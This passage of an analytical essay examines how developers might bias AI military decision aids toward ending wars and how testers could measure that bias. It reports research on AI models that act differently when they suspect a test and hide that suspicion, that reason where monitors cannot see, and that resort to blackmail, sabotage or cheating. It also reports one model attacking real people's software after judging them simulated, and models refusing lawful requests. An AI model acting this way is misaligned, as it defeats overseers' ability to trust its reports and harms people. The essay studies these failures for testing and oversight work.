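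Lowering the temperature is an even less reliable way to make a model peaceful. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of each candidate word is proportional to the square of its probability at 1. Suppose a model answers "truce" 70% of the time and "attack" 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, so at 0.5 it answers "truce" about 84% of the time. If the starting percentages were reversed, it would answer "attack" about 84% of the time. Lowering the temperature helped with Mistral, presumably because its most likely moves were mild. A low temperature can also hide a model's uncertainty. The contradictions that Jensen and colleagues found at a temperature of 1 would largely disappear near zero, even in a model that was almost evenly split.

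Asking a model to think before answering doesn't always make its advice less aggressive either. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country that could win a contest at once by launching nuclear weapons, with no risk of retaliation. When the country was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%. When the prompt was still in English but told the model to write its analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37%. So Elbaum and Panter's prompts probably worked because of what they told the model to think about.

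The effect of language also varied with the model and the situation. Translating the whole prompt into Japanese cut Sonnet's launches from 93% to 17% when neither side was ahead, but only from 97% to 90% when the country was about to lose. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. A prompt that restrains one model in one crisis may therefore fail to restrain another model, or the same model in a different crisis.

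The results of such experiments are also easy to overstate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland. In the English-language games, 10.7% of moves were escalatory with a plain prompt, 28.6% with a prompt that presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9% with one that instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. The legal prompt produced no less escalation than the plain one, though Adl and Williams conclude that legal language sharply reduces escalation. A better test would compare prompts about coercion with and without the legal language. A mock program, not a real model, also seems to have produced about an eighth of the English games.

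One advantage of prompts over the methods below is that a minister or a parliamentary committee can read the sentence that creates the bias and ask for its removal. But a staff officer who wants different advice can also easily delete that sentence.

### Supplied documents and new training text

Elbaum and Panter's least effective prompt gave the model information but no instructions for using it. It summarised, in about 50 words, a review of escalation research by the think tank RAND, including the point that adversaries might misinterpret new technologies. Longer and more specific documents might work better, and Elbaum and Panter suggest testing retrieval-augmented generation, which CSIS used to draft its Ukraine agreements. Those drafts still omitted essential terms, so good documents don't guarantee good advice.

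Panda and Reddie would correct the imbalance they see in the training text by having nuclear strategists write more about restraint, ways out of a crisis and how to end a war. They particularly want work on how a country can tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Leaders could use such work too, so it would be worth writing even if no model learned from it.

There is good evidence that adding text to a model's training data can change its choices, but not yet that it can change its choices about war. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and tested how often each model chose a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, over an acceptable one. A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented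 documents in which AI systems behaved well, the rate fell to 9%. It also fell, from 40% to 6%, on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After both models received the same fine-tuning and a prompt telling them to be helpful and harmless, the rates were 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the other.

Panda and Reddie's proposal would need far more text than nuclear strategists could write. One per cent of 550 billion tokens is 5.5 billion, or nearly 1.4 million articles on war termination if each has 4,000 tokens. Language models wrote the documents for Tice and colleagues, and they would have to write most of these articles too. Someone would then have to check that the new text included truces that collapsed as well as those that held.

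Smaller amounts of training data can work, but the effect may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The comparison favours the documents, because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training.

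Later training that conflicts with the preference does more damage to it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. The model first read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the training decisions with ones that put profit first, it followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter, and still claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit.

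Something similar could easily happen to a model built for an army. Its developers might train it on a collection of writing about armistices, then fine-tune it on planning exercises that give the highest mark for taking the objective. If a few of those exercises rewarded victory even when good peace terms were available, the model might speak in favour of negotiation but produce plans that take risks to win.

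Baines and colleagues also found that models did not reliably learn rules from the text if the fine-tuning never demonstrated them. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in their largest model, which still got nearly half the decisions wrong. Similarly, a model trained on general writing about peace may fail to apply it to a kind of war that is missing from the fine-tuning examples.

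### Fine-tuning on preferred answers

Fine-tuning can train the advice itself. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, starts from pairs of answers with one marked as better, as human feedback does, but needs no second model to predict the verdicts. A program measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If we call the logarithm of that relative increase m, the program adjusts the model to reduce

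−log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

and β is a setting that controls how closely the model keeps to its original behaviour. The quantity is large when m is negative and shrinks towards zero as m grows, so each pair pushes the model towards the preferred answer.

The model learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which may not be what the developers intended. Suppose the prompt describes a stalemate in which the front has not moved for eight months, each side is losing 2,000 soldiers a month, and the enemy has hinted that it would accept a ceasefire. The table shows two pairs that developers might write.

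| Pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards enforceable terms | Offer a ceasefire on the present line. Both armies pull back two kilometres, foreign monitors patrol the gap, and an outside power promises to help whichever side is attacked. | Negotiate now. Only dialogue can bring a lasting peace. |
| Rewards any mention of peace | Negotiate now. Only dialogue can bring a lasting peace. | Hold the line this winter. The enemy is short of shells and will probably offer better terms in spring. |

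Both answers in the first pair favour stopping, so the model is not rewarded for merely recommending talks. It has to propose terms that address the danger of a renewed attack. In the second pair, the preferred answer's only merit is that it calls for negotiation, since it contains no terms and no facts about the war.

Suppose the developers write thousands of pairs like the second, and training on them multiplies the odds of answering "negotiate" by 50. In a stalemate where the model used to be evenly split, it now answers "negotiate" 98% of the time. If a defender has nearly expelled an invader and could finish with few further losses, the model's odds might have been 7 to 1 in favour of fighting on. They become 50 to 7 in favour of negotiating, so it answers "negotiate" 88% of the time. Even if the enemy is plainly preparing to break any truce, and the odds were 20 to 1 against negotiating,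 the model now recommends it 71% of the time. Every pair raises the odds of "negotiate", so with enough training the model nearly always gives that answer. It could in principle have learned to do so only in stalemates, but nothing in the pairs trained it to.

λ describes a different bias, under which the threshold for attacking rises with the cost. For the rail junction, λ = 0.5 put the threshold at a 45% chance of success, and if the cost dropped from 30 to 10, the threshold would drop to 15%. To teach a model that rule, developers need pairs on both sides of the threshold and at many costs, including pairs in which "negotiate" is the rejected answer. The preferred answers should also state the weight, so that the minister can remove it.

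If every preferred answer includes monitors and a guarantor, as in the first pair, the model may propose them even when no country is willing to send troops. In some pairs, the rejected answer should therefore contain terms that depend on help nobody has offered.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove a misleading pattern in them. They propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the misleading feature, with each answer marked as preferred half the time. In the war example, both answers might propose identical terms, one in plain language and the other with an added paragraph about the blessings of peace. If developers add 100 ties to 100 pairs that all reward the language of peace, the answer with that language is preferred in 150 of 200 comparisons, so the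 trained model should prefer it about 75% of the time instead of approaching 100%. Because the ties only weaken the preference, developers also have to remove the flawed pairs.

Moya and colleagues did not test advice about war, but similar shortcuts are common. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) lists length, formatting and agreement with the user among the features that have wrongly raised quality scores from models trained to predict human ratings. If Payne is right that human feedback caused GPT-5.2's restraint, raters who praised diplomatic language may have had the same effect as the second pair, even if they saw no examples about war.

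### Written principles

Developers can write down what they want and have a model produce the training examples, instead of judging thousands of answers by hand. Anthropic does this with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), though the company keeps many details of the training private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete version of the method for small models in *Open Character Training*.

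The researchers began with about ten first-person statements for each character they wanted. For a decision aid, one might read: "Before I recommend another offensive, I set out the best terms the enemy might accept and what would make those terms hold." A larger model then answered a set of questions with the statements in its prompt, while the model in training answered the same questions without them. The researchers used the larger model's answers as the preferred ones and the other model's as the rejected ones in the kind of fine-tuning described above. The trained model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

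The 11 characters included a sarcastic one and a loving one, but none that advised on war. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the fine-tuned ones generally stayed in character better than models that were only prompted. For an army, that durability is useful only if the statements are right, since it also makes a bad principle harder to remove. Maiya and colleagues also say the training changed the models' manner more than the content of their answers. In their example, the original model and the retrained versions all declined to help a user buy steroids, each in a different tone. A model trained to love peace might likewise recommend the same offensive as before and only express more regret about it.

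Training examples that explain the reasons for a choice seem to change a model's behaviour as well as its tone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

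A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. Those conversations are closer to a decision aid's job than the tests are. Most of the benefit came from a final step, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. This suggests that the preferred answers about a truce should explain why the enemy would keep the terms and what would justify fighting on, as well as list the terms.

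But honest advisers can disagree about a truce, whereas everyone involved could agree that blackmail was wrong. A model that rewrites answers to fit the principles may therefore be filling gaps in the principles with its own opinions. For example, "Prefer peace where the terms are acceptable" leaves the model to decide which terms are acceptable, which is the hard part.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution survived later training that rewarded the model for its behaviour. This seems to contradict the experiment with the ship dispatchers, where 164 examples were enough to reverse what the model had learned. The results probably differ because the later training in Kutasov's experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with the documents, whereas the 164 examples opposed what the dispatcher model had learned. An army that wants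 a model's preference for ending wars to last would have to ensure that the rest of the model's training doesn't reward the opposite.

### Steering the model's internal activations

Developers can also change a model's behaviour while it is writing, without retraining it or changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for a pattern in those numbers that corresponded to altruism. They had a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, answer 50 moral dilemmas, sometimes with instructions to be altruistic and sometimes with instructions to be selfish. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the selfish average from the altruistic one. The result is a list of numbers v, a direction from selfish to altruistic. While the model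 answered new questions, they replaced the activations a in one layer with

a + βv,

where β now sets the strength of the push (it has nothing to do with the β used in fine-tuning).

In a game where the model received $100 and could give some of it to another player, it gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a steering strength of β = 3. At higher strengths its answers became less coherent, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Strong steering in the opposite direction did not make the model reliably selfish, and in some games it offered more.

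The forgiveness results are a clearer warning for anyone who wants to steer a model towards peace. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from answers about giving people another chance, and steering with it made the model's language more forgiving in every game. But in a game where the other player had previously betrayed it, the model handed over less money as the steering increased. It wrote about rebuilding confidence, then sent a cautious sum of around $30. A decision aid steered this way might write warmly about reconciliation while recommending terms the enemy would never accept.

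These games involved small sums and anonymous players. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025) is the steering research closest to war. It steers simulated members of rival groups along a "hostility" direction and has raters score their replies. It studies hostility between groups, not the terms on which governments stop fighting, and a less hostile tone is not evidence of a better settlement.

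Steering could also undermine the separation between an adviser's values and its facts. Sun and Zhang found that the directions for a model's own altruism and for the altruism it expects from others partly overlap. Pushing a model towards forgiveness might therefore also raise its estimate of how forgiving the enemy will be. For the bare ceasefire with a 40% chance of collapse, the expected harm was 24 units. If steering lowers the model's estimate of that chance to 25%, the reported harm falls to 15, and the minister sees only the lower figure. Developers would have to compare the model's forecasts with and without steering before claiming to have changed only its preferences. A ministry could do this itself with a model whose internal numbers are public, such as Mistral-7B, but would depend on the supplier for a closed commercial model.

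## Testing whether the preference is present and holds

A supplier that has trained a model to favour ending wars needs to know whether the training worked, and a buyer who never asked for such a bias may want to check whether the model has one anyway. Both can measure λ without seeing the model's training, by varying the losses from fighting and recording when the advice changes.

### The cost at which the advice flips

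In the example of the rail junction, the attack has a 40% chance of gaining something worth 100, so pV = 40. Testers give the aid this case again and again, with a slightly higher cost C each time. An unbiased aid recommends the attack until the cost reaches 40. If the aid switches to "stop" at a cost of 27, then (1 + λ) × 27 = 40, so

λ = 40/27 − 1 ≈ 0.48.

A language model rarely switches its recommendation at a single cost, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The flip is then the cost at which the model recommends each course half the time. Suppose the share of "continue" answers around that point falls by 8 percentage points for each extra unit of cost. With a hundred runs at one cost, testers can measure the share to within about 10 points, and so locate the flip to within about 1.25 units. The true λ could then be between 0.42 and 0.55. Testers should also shuffle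 the options, as Jensen and colleagues did on every run, because models tend to favour certain positions in a list. If "stop" always came first, a habit of choosing the first option would look like a bias toward ending the war.

A single flip does not show that the aid is weighting costs, because the aid might instead be subtracting a fixed 13 units from any plan to fight. Repeating the test with larger and smaller gains distinguishes these two explanations, and also shows whether the model has just learned to answer "negotiate".

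| Expected gain, pV | Unbiased aid flips at | λ = 0.48 flips at | Fixed penalty of 13 flips at | Model that always says "negotiate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 13.5 | 7 | Never recommends attack |
| 40 | 40 | 27 | 27 | Never recommends attack |
| 80 | 80 | 54 | 67 | Never recommends attack |

These tests still cannot distinguish a preference for ending the war from an aversion to attacking. To separate the two, testers can give the aid three options: attack, hold the line, or offer a truce on stated terms. They can then raise the number of soldiers who die each month while the army holds the line. An aid that keeps recommending "hold" however many die is avoiding attacks rather than trying to end the war.

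Testers can also worsen the terms of the truce until the aid rejects it. In the disputed-territory example, where A has a 60% chance of winning and war costs it 0.10, a λ of 0.5 lowers the least that A should accept from 0.50 to 0.45. If the aid accepts terms as low as 0.30, the implied λ is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.10 − 1 = 2. An aid with an implied λ of 0.48 on attacks and 2 on terms has a separate tendency to accommodate the enemy, which a test limited to attacks would miss.

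### Telling a weight from a shaded forecast

All of these cases state the chance of success, so much of the test is arithmetic. In real use, the aid has to estimate that chance from reports. If it reads the reports on the rail junction and changes its advice at a cost of about 27, it may be weighting the cost or skewing its estimate of the chance. Testers can't tell which from the advice alone, so they have to look at the forecasts.

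One check is to compare the aid's forecasts with the results of past offensives. Suppose the aid gives each of 100 offensives a 27% chance of success, and 40 succeeded. If the forecasts were right, 40 or more successes would happen well under 1% of the time, so the aid is too pessimistic. With only 20 offensives, eight or more successes would happen by chance about one time in seven.

A pessimistic forecast may be an honest mistake. To find out whether the aid is steering the decision, testers can ask for the same forecast twice, once as a question about military history and once in a briefing for a minister who is about to decide. If the aid is forecasting honestly, it will give the same number both times.

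The main difficulty is that a model has probably read how famous offensives turned out. The experts who wrote Jensen's scenarios took situations from studies of real crises and generalised them until they no longer described a particular case. That works for testing choices but is risky for testing forecasts, because the historical result may no longer be the right answer once the details have changed. Forecasts about a current war, such as whether a town will change hands this month, avoid the problem, though collecting a hundred could take many months.

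Testers can run another check without knowing the outcome. They tell the aid that it is advising A and ask for A's chance of winning, then swap the countries' names so that it is advising B and ask for B's chance. If one side must win, the two answers should add up to 100%. With true chances of 60% and 40%, an aid that divides its client's chance by 1.5 will report 40% to A and 27% to B, a total of 67%. An aid that had only misjudged A's army would raise one answer and lower the other, and the total would stay at 100%.

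Swapping the names also shows whether the bias depends on which country the aid is advising. The advice might flip at 27 for one country and at 36 for another, which means a λ of 0.48 for the first and 0.11 for the second. Countries can have good reasons to act differently, but that is a weaker defence of the gap when the prompt fixes the chance of success, the gain and the cost. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation built on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. If both sides in a war used the same aid, its advice could favour settling more strongly for one side than for the other.

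### One sentence about being tested

These measurements are useful only if the aid gives the same advice in a test as it does in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) examined this for decisions to start a war. Twenty models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, played a leader who could launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy. Each prompt gave five forecasts, each either "low" or "high", making 32 combinations. The models rated their willingness to order the war from 0 to 100.

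Every model judged every combination ten times with the plain prompt and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Across the 12,800 judgments, average willingness was 20.72 without the sentence and 7.29 with it. Willingness fell for all 20 models, least for Gemini 3.5 Flash (by 5.41 points) and most for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (from 26.83 to 0.06).

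The sentence also changed which facts mattered. With the sentence included, the ratings bunched near zero, so Chupilkin measured each forecast's effect in standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of a model's ratings.

| Forecast changed from low to high | Effect on willingness, plain prompt | Effect with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | +1.14 | +0.79 |
| Domestic support | +0.60 | +0.30 |
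| Civilian victims | −0.81 | −0.88 |
| Military victims | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Economic cost | −0.29 | −0.08 |

With the plain prompt, the probability of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models. With the added sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the probability of success had less effect than before. The increase in the effect of civilian victims is small enough to be due to chance.

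Did the sentence act like a bias weight? Relative to success, civilian deaths counted for about 57% more, as if λ were 0.57. But soldiers' deaths counted for about half as much as before and economic cost for 60% less, so the three costs together gained only about 9% on success. Average willingness meanwhile fell by almost two-thirds. Most of that looks like a general reluctance to say yes to a war, closer to a fixed penalty than to a heavier weight on its costs. ("Low" and "high" have no units, so these ratios can't be used to set a λ. A version of the experiment with actual numbers of deaths could do that.)

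The result does not show that the models were being deceptive. A model may take the phrase "human values" as a hint about which considerations to apply, and Chupilkin's design can't separate the effect of that phrase from the effect of the word "tested".

Some evidence suggests that a hint about a test's purpose affects a model more than knowing it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use, on long tasks where they met warnings or restrictions. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Naming the wrong purpose pushed its results in the opposite direction from naming the right one. All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real work, so testers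 can't assume that a model always behaves better in a test than in real use.

Chupilkin's experiment is about starting wars, which is a different decision from ending them. Refusing to order an invasion leaves things as they are, whereas a government already at war has to change course to stop. A model that becomes more cautious when a prompt looks like a test might recommend a truce, or it might recommend no change and let the fighting go on. An experiment on ending wars would present a war in progress and an offer of terms, and vary the casualties, the enemy's record of keeping its word and the presence of monitors.

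### Models that notice the test

Many newer models suspect they are being tested even when testers don't mention a test, which is called evaluation awareness. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

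A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, cites AISI results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Reading a model's notes may not help for much longer. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Weighing a truce is a different kind of problem, but a model that can do that much reasoning without writing it down could reach a recommendation for reasons its notes don't include.

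A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's answers, and developers publish much less about whether it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, yet gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. The size of the effect can also differ sharply between versions. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and, by its own account, very tentative experiment in which two of Anthropic's models were given a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An army that had found that its aid ignored such cues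 would therefore have to check again after every update.

The opposite mistake, taking a real crisis for an exercise, may be worse in a war. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply of real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A decision aid that made this mistake might recommend a move it would never recommend if it believed people would die.

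Researchers sometimes encourage that belief to get an answer at all. Touchent presented the choice of whether to launch nuclear weapons as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused the direct question. The study's launch rates therefore come from models that had good reason to think nobody would be hurt.

The best precaution is to measure λ in more than one setting and report the difference. If an aid flips at 27 in an obvious test and at 38 in what looks like ordinary staff work, its λ is 0.48 in the first setting and only 0.05 in the second. Testers can make the second setting realistic by replaying past requests with only the cost changed. Slipping invented cases into a headquarters' daily work would be more convincing, but a false casualty report could then reach a minister. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed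 tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to make a model misbehave. For a decision aid, monitoring would include keeping the forecasts and recommendations it gave in real decisions, so that auditors could later estimate its λ from them.

### Rewording and translation

The flip can also move for reasons unrelated to tests. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changed the decisions of the models of the time. Newer models' decisions still vary between runs, with 43% agreement in the nuclear benchmark. Testers therefore need to measure λ with many wordings of the same case. If ten versions produce flips between 22 and 38, λ ranges from 0.82 down to 0.05, and the person drafting the question influences the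 advice more than the person who set the weight.

Translation is a severe form of rewording. The table shows how often three of the models in Touchent's August 2026 experiment recommended a nuclear launch when their country was already far ahead and would win without one, based on 30 runs in each language.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
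| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Both Sonnet and Gemini were more restrained in Japanese, which Touchent links to how Japanese writing treats nuclear weapons. But French stopped Sonnet from launching at all and made Gemini launch every time, so a language's effect can depend on the model. NATO works in English and French, so two officials who asked Gemini the same question in different languages could receive opposite advice.

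Touchent also counted moral words in Sonnet's English reasoning, although the prompt contained none. In the 13 runs where the model mentioned things such as civilians or genocide, it launched once. In the other 17, it launched 11 times. The words may not have caused the restraint, since the model writes its reasons and its decision together. An easy follow-up would be to add one neutral sentence about civilians to the prompt and measure how far the flip moves. If it moves a long way, the λ measured without that sentence would be a poor predictor of advice based on real field reports, many of which mention civilians.

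### What a clean record can show

Sonnet's 0% in Japanese comes from 30 runs. How low can we conclude the true rate is? If an aid fails with probability r on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − r)^n.

An aid that fails in 1% of uses would still pass 300 tests in a row about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%). After 300 runs without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after n runs without a failure is 3/n.

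| Independent runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A limit of 1% would be acceptable for an aid that summarises news. But if staff consult an aid 10,000 times during a war, that limit allows about 100 failures, and any one of them could be a recommendation to accept a truce that the enemy is about to break. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

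Independent test scenarios are harder to get than a large number of runs. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but from only 151 scenarios. If a model always fails in a certain kind of crisis, asking about other kinds thousands of times will not reveal it. Even if every answer in the benchmark had been faultless, a cautious tester who counted each scenario once would have claimed only that the failure rate was below about 2%, because 3/151 is about 0.02. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 different scenarios, more than two experts can write. Models could write them, but a model would probably leave out any kind of crisis that was missing from its training data.

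Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. Testers should count refusals separately, because a refusal to plan an offensive can look like a preference for peace but gives the minister no advice about ending the war. The models were also better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values, so a good score on reading reports does not show that an aid can judge a truce.

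### An argument that outsiders can check

No single test covers all of this, which is a reason to ask for a safety case, as Matlin does for wargames that inform planning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades, and that the argument should cover a system from development until after deployment. A test score can be part of the evidence, but the developer must also explain why it supports the claim.

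For a biased decision aid, the claim might be that it applies a λ of 0.5 to the costs of further fighting, reports its forecasts without shading and behaves the same way in use as in tests. Each part needs its own evidence, and the case should state what result would disprove it. For example, the claim about shading would fail if the forecasts given to the two sides regularly added up to less than 100%. The case should also state the conditions it covers. Evidence from stalemates between two armies would not support using the aid in a civil war or in an untested language.

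The weakest step in the argument will usually be the inference from test results to behaviour in use. An engineer can argue that a brake which stopped a train in trials will stop it in service, because a brake does not behave differently when it is being tested. A decision aid might, so its developers would have to show how much its advice changes when it detects signs of a test, and accept a wider margin of error if they can't. The argument also stops being valid when the supplier changes the model, so a ministry that wants each new version within weeks needs tests it can repeat in days.

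A government that wants to hide its λ from the enemy could still publish the methods and conditions. Even a complete safety case would establish only that the aid does what its developers intended, not whether 0.5 was a wise choice.

### Whether one state could verify another's aid

A treaty requiring two rivals to keep the bias in their decision aids would work only if each could check that the other had complied. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at a US government laboratory, conclude in their June paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

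Fujimoto and Benz contrast inspecting a language model with inspecting missiles. Inspectors for the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They used a detector to measure neutrons from the warheads, and experts from both sides could check the reading against an agreed standard. Researchers have started to work out what the numbers inside a language model do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the researchers' methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

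The treaty banning biological weapons may be a closer comparison. It still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because so many governments and companies do the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. Software is even harder to inspect because it has no physical form and changes quickly.

Fujimoto and Benz propose that governments agree on which parts of a system to share for inspection, such as the model's internal numbers, its code, its training data or its logs. An inspection of λ might not need all of these. A could run its aid on a sealed computer while B's inspectors typed in their own cases and looked for the flip. A could also give the inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files change. The inspectors could use it later to check whether the files were still the same.

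Even then, the inspection would establish little about A's decisions. A sentence in the system prompt could cancel the bias, so the fingerprint would have to cover the prompt and any documents the aid consults. A could keep a second aid hidden from the inspectors, or its leader could ignore the inspected one. B would also learn the worst offer A's aid would accept. A government might reasonably refuse inspection for that reason alone, and critics of arms control whom Fujimoto and Benz cite already worry that transparency exposes weaknesses to an adversary.

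The paper's other main proposal is to monitor the computing power that goes into military AI, which is easier to measure than behaviour. Monitoring might reveal that a rival was training a large new model, but it would not reveal the value of λ, because weighting costs at 1.5 takes no more computing power than weighting them at 1.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for binding limits, and describe confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without requiring agreed limits. For example, two governments could give their decision aids the same fictional wars and exchange the answers. Each would learn which terms the other's aid treated as acceptable and where the two forecasts disagreed, but would have to trust the other government about which system had produced its answers.
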